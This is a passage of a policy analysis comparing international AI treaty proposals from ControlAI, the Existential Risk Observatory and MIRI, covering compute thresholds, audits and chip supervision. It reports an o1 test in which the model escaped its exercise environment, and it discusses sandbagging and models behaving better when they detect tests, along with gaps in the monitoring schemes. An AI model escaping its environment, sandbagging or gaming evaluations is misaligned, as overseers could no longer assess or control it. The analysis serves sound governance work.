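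The third prohibition concerns AI that can escape the environment its developer has put it in. Miotti cites OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model, in which testers gave the model a security exercise that was broken by mistake. The model gained control of the virtual machine running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. ControlAI would also let the regulator forbid a model from using outside networks even when its developer allows it. Many current AI products work by browsing the internet and operating other software, so the regulator would have wide discretion over them.

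All of these rules would be hard to enforce against a company that stays below both thresholds. It never applies for a licence, so the regulator may not know it exists. The authorities would probably learn of a violation from a whistleblower, or after something had gone wrong.

### AI that improves AI

The fourth prohibition, on AI systems that improve other AI systems, has caused the most argument. Miotti considers it essential because an AI that can improve itself could soon get around any other limit. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* would drop it, arguing that it adds little protection beyond the other conditions and that any version strong enough to matter would be too unpopular to pass.

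ControlAI replied that the rule applies only to "found systems", meaning programs found by a computer through mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. In its view, this leaves most software alone and affects only a very small share of AI activity. The commenter then asked whether the definition would include nearly every useful AI system, such as ChatGPT, since developers create all of them by optimisation.

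The rule against AIs improving AIs applies only when both the AI doing the improving and the AI being improved are found systems. A lawyer who drafts a contract with ChatGPT is not using it to improve an AI, but a researcher who uses it to write training code for the next ChatGPT probably is. Miotti would forbid GPT-4 from helping "considerably" with the development of GPT-5, but would allow an AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development and let Nvidia use AI to design chips. He calls the researcher's case a matter of degree, and would leave borderline cases to the courts.

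That answer was more convincing in 2024. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who set out ControlAI's more recent position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, write that developers now use AI for most software development tasks. If so, the borderline case has become the normal way of working at an AI company. Banning it would slow the whole industry, while allowing it would leave open the route to self-improvement that the rule is meant to close. The rule needs a measure of how much AI help is too much, and ControlAI has not proposed one. The exception for chip design is also generous, since better chips speed up the training of every later model.

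### Would the plan work in China?

In June 2025, Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, held an event with ControlAI to look for weaknesses in the plan. Giftson T (2025), in *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, raised the problem of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging could defeat the comparison with remote workers. Giftson T also found that Phase 0 gives states little incentive to join.

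A more detailed criticism from the event was that four of the plan's assumptions look doubtful in China. The plan relies on politically independent regulators, but Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party and often have to put political or industrial goals first. A regulator might begin by overlooking a small error in a company's reported compute and end up protecting a national champion.

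Even a determined central government would need local officials to enforce the rules. Those officials gain from growth and prestige, and a successful AI company brings both. In a similar case between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off air pollution monitors to protect their factories, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Data centres are spread across many provinces, and the compute licence depends on honest records from each of them.

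The plan also expects companies to police themselves through internal review boards. In China's very competitive technology industry, these boards are often weak or missing. The shopping company Pinduoduo released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with competitors, and nobody inside the company stopped the release. An AI company with similar habits might buy chips on the grey market or train several models below the threshold and combine them.

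Lastly, the plan assumes that China would keep wanting the agreement. China still has trouble making the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it has reason to cooperate in exchange for access to foreign ones. That reason will weaken as its own industry improves. The plan waits until Phase 1, after the national rules are in place, to deal with states that leave. Critics would rather settle the rewards (access to chips and senior roles at GUARD) and penalties (trade sanctions) from the start.

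The lack of independent regulators is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. China's nuclear regulators are not independent either, but IAEA inspectors work alongside them, and the arrangement is widely considered a success. If foreign inspectors can count the chips and check how they are being used, the local regulator's independence matters less. Inspectors could also help with dishonest local officials and companies. They could not make a government stay in an agreement that no longer suits it, and this applies to the United States as much as to China.

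Miotti responds to doubts that America and China would cooperate by arguing that the alternative is worse. If countries cannot agree to prevent superintelligence, one may try to force the others, which could mean nuclear war. He also cites the bans on biological weapons and human cloning as evidence that rivals can give up a useful technology. He admits that some states have broken the biological weapons ban. That treaty has no inspectors, which is an argument for the strong checks in his own plan.

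### ControlAI's position in 2026

ControlAI now campaigns mainly for a ban on superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include computing power and today's AI systems. They think any country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control first threatens the government of the country where it is built. Precursors have great economic and military value, so Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States, which would weaken the country while companies moved abroad or worked on better algorithms. They would regulate precursors through international agreements that take effect only once enough states have joined, whereas Miotti's 2023 treaty needed only two.

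This is in tension with the 2025 briefing, which calls for each legislature to license large training runs without waiting for others. The two positions are compatible, since a licence is much milder than a ban. But an American company that had to wait for approval when a Chinese one did not would still object to unilateral restraint, as Leahy and Alfour do in the case of data centres.

Leahy and Alfour also suggest that countries that build data centres above a certain size might face export controls, and that those that automate too much of their economy might face sanctions or trade embargoes. They say other countries would have a right of self-defence against a country pursuing superintelligence. The limit on data centre size would bring back something like the 2024 cap, but they do not give a figure.

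*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026, makes the case to a general audience. By then, the American government had introduced voluntary reviews of new models before release. It had also used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models, which led the company to disable those models. Miotti argues that such measures fall far short, because superintelligence would be a much greater threat than AI that is good at hacking. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an agreement under which members would use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it.

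The essay does not mention licences or thresholds, but monitoring would still depend on the chip supply chain and on large data centres. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. He reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits, up to a ban. Supporters of a ban also include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. This is broader support than ControlAI had in 2024, although Miotti concedes that Washington has little interest in international cooperation.

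He also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence so cheap within a few years that nobody could monitor its development. If that happened, the compute licence would fail long before the 20 years were over, and the plan would have to rely on its prohibitions. The most important of these would be the rule against AI improving AI, which is also the hardest to define and enforce.

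## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: audits above a threshold and a power to pause

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction from AI, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Experts would examine each large model during development, rather than relying on a list of abilities forbidden in advance, as ControlAI's plan does. A company could train ever larger models until a public institute found the risk unacceptable. Its government would then have to make the company stop.

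The Observatory proposed the treaty in a *TIME* magazine article in late 2024. In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, turned it into a list of provisions at the end of their review of earlier proposals.

### If-then commitments

The *TIME* article builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in the journal *Science* earlier that year. These are promises to take a specific step if a model is found to have a specific dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise to stop training if its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Until then, the promise requires little of the company beyond testing.

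Under the article's proposal, every signatory would halt potentially unsafe training within its borders once AI as a whole came too close to escaping human control. The 2025 paper applies the condition to one model at a time. This is easier to administer, because an institute can examine a model but would struggle to judge how close the whole field is to disaster.

The change also means that a finding against one model stops only its developer, rather than all developers at once. The first company to reach a dangerous ability will probably be the one in the lead, and its rivals could keep working until their own models reached it too.

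### How the treaty would work

AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold, decide how to count compute and revise both as methods changed. They could add other measures if compute proved too crude. Leaving the threshold to technical staff would make it easier to update. Heim and Koessler think a threshold may need revising every couple of months, far more often than a conference of governments could manage. But the paper names no FLOP figure, so governments would sign without knowing which companies the treaty covered. The starting thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000.

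The rules would ideally cover civilian and military models, whether companies or governments build them. The treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory like MAGIC.

Above the threshold, developers would undergo three kinds of audit:

| Audit | Likely auditor | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An AISI or another public body | Whether the model could escape control, malfunction badly or help someone do great harm |
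| Security | An accredited private firm | Whether outsiders could steal the model or break into the developer's systems |
| Governance | An accredited private firm | How the developer manages risk, and whether its staff take safety seriously |

Model audits need the most access. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only use the model as a customer would. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. The paper recommends that public bodies have at least partial white-box access, because private firms may lack the security clearance for it. For governance audits, it cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which visits nuclear plants to read their procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to risk.

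The model audits would take place during development, at intervals that the AISIs approve. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which takes about 29 days at 40% utilisation, and a thorough audit takes two weeks. If training continues during the audit, the results will describe the model as it was half a run earlier. If training pauses, the chips will sit idle for two weeks, which would cost about $34 million based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million in chip time for a run this size. A leading company could afford that, but few would volunteer to pay it several times per model.

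Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much compute each customer uses. For developers with their own data centres, governments would rely on records of chip sales, customs and financial data, satellite images and inspections. These could include challenge inspections, which one state can demand when it suspects another of cheating, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible method and monitoring devices in the chips the least feasible.

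If an AISI finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state must ensure that the model's development pauses. This makes the treaty looser than a licensing system, because a developer needs no approval to start and can continue unless stopped. The paper specifies no penalty for a government that ignores a finding and no test for when a pause should end.

### Signing before agreeing on the danger

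The main attraction of a conditional treaty is that governments can sign it while disagreeing about how near the danger is. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the debate about extinction to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. A government that agreed with him would expect never to need the power to pause, so it would see little risk in promising to use it. One that expected trouble within five years would want inspectors in place as soon as possible. Both could sign the treaty, but only the second would accept Miotti's compute cap.

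The *TIME* article argues that another advance like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, could bring human-level AI after only a few months of training. Negotiating a treaty and hiring competent examiners would take far longer, which is a reason to sign early.

A government that never expects a pause still has to open its companies to auditors and its data centres to inspectors from the start. The treaty also postpones the argument over the danger until an institute announces that a model is too dangerous. That model will probably be the most valuable its country has ever produced, so officials who doubted the risk when they signed will have a strong incentive to doubt it again. An unconditional compute cap avoids this problem because officials can calculate whether a training run exceeds it.

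By then, though, the institutes would have years of practice and perhaps experience of a few smaller pauses. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public may act only after concrete harm, so they also want companies to report incidents, which could build support for stricter measures. This gradual approach seems right, because a government is more likely to obey an institute it has worked with for years than one it has just created, but it depends on the institutes recognising the danger in time.

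### What an audit can establish

The paper gives two standards for the examiners' decision. AISIs should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause is required when they "determine" that it does. These standards leave open what happens when the examiners cannot tell. If they must order a pause when in doubt, the developer has to prove that the model is safe; otherwise, the AISI has to prove that it is dangerous.

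This matters more because tests don't usually give clear answers, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score, and nobody can list every way that AI might cause harm. They quote the UK's AI Safety Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations cannot act as a "certification" of safety.

The paper also reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous, since laboratory work takes more than book knowledge. Easy tests are therefore good for identifying weak models that pose little risk, but poor at showing whether a stronger model is dangerous. Righetti wants tests whose results would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial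 of whether non-experts could carry out the work with the model's help. Such trials are slow, so they would be hard to fit into an audit in the middle of a training run.

Righetti's argument also assumes that a model does its best on tests, so sandbagging would undermine the argument. A model that recognised a test might behave better than it otherwise would.

That possibility makes good behaviour much weaker evidence. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of an institute's tests. Under a common statistical rule, if *n* trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. For 1,000 trials, that limit is 0.3%. If the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 900 of them, and the institute counts only the other 100, the limit rises to 3%. Even that assumes the model didn't suspect a test in the remaining 100 without showing it.

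White-box access should help with models that deliberately fail tests, because auditors can train a model on the task being tested, which makes it harder for the model to conceal its abilities. It helps less with predicting what a model would do when nobody is checking. Developers already have full access, and Scholefield and colleagues report that some claim to test their own models better than outsiders can. But a developer has a conflict of interest in any test that might show its product to be dangerous, which is a good reason to give the job to a public body.

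The *TIME* article suggests letting developers of general AI continue if they show that the yearly risk of losing control of their model is below a limit such as 0.002%, which it describes as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. That is one in 50,000, five times stricter than the reactor standard of one in 10,000 cited in the 2025 paper. Even this stricter limit would allow far more expected harm from AI than from reactors if losing control meant human extinction. Core damage at a nuclear plant is a regional disaster at worst, while a 0.002% yearly risk of extinction amounts to about 160,000 expected deaths a year for each model.

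No developer could demonstrate such a figure by experience, because the same statistical rule would require about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, summed over all copies of the model. The developer would instead need a safety case that combines test results with reasoning about how the system works. The UK institute has published an outline of one, based on the claim that a model is not capable enough to carry out serious cyberattacks. Scholefield and colleagues expect early safety cases to rest on such claims of inability and hope that later ones will use mathematical proof. Developers cannot claim inability for models that can cause great harm, and the proofs do not exist yet.

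Audits of security and governance avoid most of these problems, since an inspector can check who has access to the weights without testing the model. These audits are worth having even if the rest of the treaty fails, though a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

The treaty's effect depends on whether training must pause when auditors are unsure. If it must, frontier training would probably have to stop soon after models became capable of serious harm, making the treaty a moratorium. If training can continue, auditors would catch reckless companies and obviously dangerous models but could miss a model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test. The strict version better addresses the danger the Observatory has in mind, but sceptical governments would be much more reluctant to sign it.

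### Who would do the auditing?

Scholefield and colleagues note that an AISI may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. An American institute would test American models, a Chinese institute would test Chinese ones, and each country would have to accept the other's results. They suggest mutual recognition between institutes, with regional institutes for countries that have none. Mutual recognition works for products such as toasters because a second country can buy one and test it. With AI models, each government would have to trust its main rival to report truthfully that the rival's best model was too dangerous to finish. Sending foreign auditors instead would again risk exposing secrets, the problem Carlsmith raises.

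Neither the United States nor China has an institute with the necessary powers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American agency is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified testing process focused on cybersecurity, but the process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it. China also has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. In both countries, according to the Asia Society, the people with authority tend not to be the ones who know how to test models.

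The treaty would have AI safety institutes set the threshold, approve the timing of audits and trigger pauses. For this to work, the United States and China would each have to give one body far more power than any has now. The network of institutes is growing elsewhere, and LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, reports that Germany is setting up one inspired by Britain's. That adds expertise, but the most important models will still come from the United States and China.

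### Where governments stand in late 2026

The Observatory insists that the treaty include both countries. In September 2026 the American government accepted roughly half of it. President Trump and six leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of "super intelligence", the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits will be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

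The commentator Faran Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that the accord includes external audits during training, which are close to what the Conditional AI Safety Treaty asks for. But Mahmood points out that nothing in the accord legally compels the companies to act. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If an auditor told a company that its model was dangerous, the company could ignore the advice.

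Earlier in 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models, which showed that the American government can stop a model. The company said the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the magazine War on the Rocks. The treaty would tie this kind of power to an examiner's findings, which would make its use more predictable for companies but limit governments' discretion.

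Talks with China have started, but they are much more modest. Trump and Xi Jinping met in September and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In its account of the meeting, China referred to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Either country could eventually use the incident channel to tell the other about a failed audit, but the channel does not require either to audit or pause.

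Some American analysts wanted more from the dialogue. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favoured a smaller step it calls "safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety work and the two share selected information about threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. That would at least help their examiners learn to use the same terms.

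The leaders still disagreed when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is closer to the treaty's purpose, but calling for human control does not commit China to letting an examiner halt one of its companies.

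Britain has laid some of the groundwork for such a treaty. It held the first global AI safety summit in 2023, and its AI safety institute published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. The British and American institutes have also jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scholefield and colleagues take those tests as evidence that public bodies can audit advanced models and share what they find. But the British institute is not a regulator, so it could not have stopped either company if the results had been alarming. Britain is due to hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the group would be a natural place to propose something stronger because the United States and China are both members.

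### Would the leader accept a pause?

The balance of power may be a bigger obstacle than the wording. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and says American policymakers want to extend that lead to as much as two years before negotiating. They hope China would then settle quickly to avoid a worse deal later. In Mahmood's view, past arms control agreements were between equals, or came after the weaker side had concluded it could not win. The treaties that limited nuclear warheads, for instance, set identical limits for both sides.

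Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual agreement.

In this respect, the 2025 version of the treaty gives China a reason to sign and the United States a reason to refuse. It does not fix the countries' ranking, and its pauses would probably fall on an American company first. Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, until their own models failed the same audit. The leading country would find the general halt in the *TIME* article easier to accept, because it would stop both countries at once and preserve the gap between them, but then Salib's objection would apply in Beijing. As a compromise, a finding against one model might trigger an immediate audit of every model of similar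 ability, wherever it was, with all of them paused until the results came in.

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more hopeful about the incentives. In a 2026 essay for *Just Security*, titled *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Mahmood describes the same race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Mahmood is right, an agreement needs penalties or rewards large enough to make restraint the better choice, because reassurance is not enough.

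Carlsmith's illustrative risks (50% if a country wins the race, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes) describe a different situation, in which a country does best to hold back if its rival does too. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps its promise to hold back. A country that holds back faces a risk of 10% × *p* + 60% × (1 − *p*), and one that races and wins faces 50%. Holding back is safer whenever *p* is above 20%, so even quite weak inspections might be enough.

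A government that worries less about AI needs much more reassurance. If it puts the three risks at 5%, 15% and 1%, then by the same calculation it should hold back only when it is more than 71% sure that its rival will too. Good verification can thus make up for some disagreement about the danger, as a conditional treaty requires. Similarly, Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a pact in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes and is meant to work without trust. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, though they see limits to it.

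In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Adding such constraints to the Observatory's treaty would extend it to deployment, which the 2025 provisions leave out although a model can do much of its harm there. It would also give inspectors questions of fact to settle, such as whether a company trained a model in an approved data centre or released it before an audit had ended. Rivals could agree on the answers more easily than on whether a model is safe. A treaty could make the checkable duties binding first and require a pause whenever a company broke one, so that an unclear audit would not be the only reason to stop.

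## The MIRI draft agreement: a ban, a licensed band and supervised chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to stop large training runs without waiting for an audit to find a dangerous model. In November 2025, its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban large training runs, license medium-sized ones, supervise most AI chips and restrict some AI research. The halt might last for decades.

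### From the book's treaty to a two-power agreement

The draft develops an idea from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same compute thresholds as the November draft and the same limit of 16 H100s for an unsupervised cluster. (The book itself gives a lower figure, eight, as clearly safe.)

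The two texts differ mainly in who is in charge. The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council, including permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority could order an inspection. If the agency did not respond to an application to train a model within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. In the November draft, the council consists of the United States and China, which must agree on everything, and applications are no longer approved by default. Each country would also use its own intelligence services to check on the other. This arrangement takes away other countries' votes, but it is more realistic, since neither the United States nor China is likely to trust its security to an agency where other countries could outvote it.

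MIRI has not changed the numbers since. Its *Summary* (2026) repeated them in May, as did the conference version of the paper in July. The newer work deals with weak points in the plan. In June, Scher published a paper on how to verify the research restrictions, and MIRI has posted studies of secret training across many sites and of the growing use of computation at inference.

### The training rules

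| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The general ban starts at the same level as in Miotti's 2023 treaty, but the regulated band starts ten times higher.

A university that wants to train a new model with 10^23 FLOP, for example, must first give the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, access to its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector then come to the data centre, and either can refuse permission or demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which is meant to keep newly invented algorithms out of permitted runs. During training, the technical body can ask for copies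 of the unfinished model and order a pause if it finds something worrying.

The draft requires a very strict licence for fairly cheap runs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs about $1 million, so a run at the bottom of the licensed band would cost about $10,000. A French laboratory would need written permission from two foreign governments to run an experiment of that size. The draft sets no deadline for their decision and gives no estimate of how many inspectors the system would need.

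The approved list also raises a smaller version of Carlsmith's problem with secrets. A company that wanted to use a proprietary method would presumably have to disclose it to get it listed. But such secrets would be worth less under the agreement, because nobody could use them to train a frontier model.

The draft specifies how to count operations, which Miotti's treaty and ControlAI's briefing do not. Developers must count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not lower a run's count.

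Existing models of any size could stay in use. Miotti's treaty would have required governments to withdraw Llama 3.1 405B, but Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using models they can download. They would instead limit further training of these models to 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large improvements. The limit applies to each run separately, so a developer could split a big post-training job into many runs just under 10^22 FLOP and report none of them. Counting all of a model's training together would remove this loophole from the rules, but inspectors would still have trouble detecting small runs.

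The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Some of the excepted runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The United States or China could veto any exception.

### Why the limits are below existing models

A limit of 10^24 FLOP was already low in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They don't think those models were dangerous enough to justify a ban, but they set the limit lower because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

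MIRI would prefer to limit AI abilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training. Scaling laws predict how much better a model will get at predicting text, but nobody has a reliable way to convert that into a forecast of abilities such as doing AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

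The low limit also allows for progress in training methods before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined happening one to two years after publication. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 10^24 FLOP limit, which looked far too strict in November 2025, would allow a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 about 15 months later and one as good as gpt-oss-120B after about 18. MIRI suspects that the real rate is much faster.

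Even so, MIRI describes its compute thresholds as a gamble. They are safe only if nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods that exist when the agreement starts, or with 10^22 FLOP using methods developed illegally afterwards. The second condition matters because nobody would review the code of runs below 10^22 FLOP.

The argument from uncertainty justifies a limit well below the frontier if one accepts that the worst outcome is extinction, but it doesn't justify 10^24 specifically. The same reasoning could support 10^23, and a government that thought superintelligence was decades away could use the same evidence to defend 10^26. The draft lets the technical body revise the thresholds, so the starting number matters less than whether both countries would agree to lower it later.

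### From registration to custody

The MIRI draft goes beyond an ordinary chip register, because the authorities would also control where owners keep their chips and how they use them.

The rules would apply to any set of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on the same task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the rules. Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could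 not report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it was, with inspectors and cameras added, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden, because companies that rent cloud computing already use chips remotely. Inspectors should be able to reach every site from an international airport within about 12 hours. Concentrating the chips would also make them easier to disable if a government broke the agreement.

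The inspectors' main job would be to distinguish training from inference. With 2025 methods, chips in a training run exchange far more data than chips running a finished model, so slow cables between them would allow inference while making large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

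This is a much stronger use limit than any in ControlAI's plan or the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, because it does not depend on the owner's honesty. But the technology is immature. Scher and colleagues expect that chips that outsiders could monitor securely from a distance would take another two to five years to develop, so people would have to be on site until then. The draft would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres. That may be the only way to get those agencies to accept the agreement, but a rival would most expect to find a secret project at those sites.

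### Finding the chips

Governments would look for the largest clusters first. In the following table, based on the timetable in the paper's appendix, the last column shows how long a cluster of the minimum size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation:

| Deadline | Clusters to find | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | 12 days |
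| Day 100 | Over 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | 731 days |

The deadlines closely follow the last column, so authorities would find a cluster of the minimum size shortly before it could finish a forbidden run. The deadlines work less well for larger clusters in each group. One with 9,000 H100s could finish in 1.3 days, but authorities would have ten days to find it. The timetable also conflicts with the draft's text, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, including those the appendix expects to take up to two years to find.

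Very large data centres are easy to find. Satellites can see their buildings, power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to make sure that nobody has converted one into a secret data centre. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a cluster of 16 uses no more than a short street. For clusters of a hundred chips or fewer, the authorities would have to rely on other evidence:

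- They could compare owners' reports with the sales records of chip makers, server companies and resellers.
- They could interview people who build, cool and repair data centres.
- They could buy chips from small owners, or offer cheap electricity to those who moved their chips into a supervised facility.
- Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers.
- Whistleblowers could report hidden chips and receive asylum abroad.

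Sales records would miss many smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 in a single cluster could reach the ban's compute threshold within hours. Most of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare, but the United States would have no purchase records to check the declaration against.

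New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Monitoring would start at the factories that produce processors and high-bandwidth memory, and would continue until the chips were in a declared facility. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but both council members would have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country could use it to produce chips for years after leaving the agreement. Non-members could normally buy neither chips nor chipmaking equipment.

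The draft allows but does not require the council to limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, to make breakout slower. It does not otherwise cap a member's total stock, so a country could legally accumulate a very large number of supervised chips.

### What 16 chips can do

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to leave hobbyists alone while making an illegal training run too slow to be practical. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed to 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and 50% utilisation:

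**16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP each second**

Dividing 10^24 by this speed gives 63 million seconds, or about 730 days. The next table also shows the result for 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation:

| Limit | 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 16-bit, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 183 days |
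| 10^24 FLOP (general ban) | 731 days | 5 years |

The limit works well for the general ban. If a training run lasts no longer than a year, as Erben and colleagues expect, 16 chips can supply only about half the banned amount of training compute.

It does not protect the other two limits. Anyone with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could skip the approval process and finish a 10^22 FLOP run in a week. The same chips could break the post-training limit in ten weeks if the model was small enough to train on them. Breaking that limit could matter more than training a small new model, because post-training starts from a system that may have taken far more than 10^24 FLOP to build. With an unsupervised limit of two chips, it would take more than a year and a half instead of ten weeks, but the search for chips would be far harder.

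Small clusters could also work together. Ten of them, linked without loss of efficiency, would reach the general ban's threshold in 73 days. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that share a task as a single cluster wherever they are, but the separate sites would not appear in the register. Members would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice people buying and combining loose chips. ControlAI's compute licence starts at about 100 H100s, which leaves a larger gap, although ControlAI's training threshold is also ten times higher.

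MIRI accepts that authorities probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and suggests in the draft that the limit might have to fall to eight. The chip rules would therefore control data centres well but small clusters only partly, which is one reason the agreement also restricts research.

### Restricting research

Because better algorithms could make up for limits on compute, the draft also covers research on much better or more efficient ways of training general AI, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

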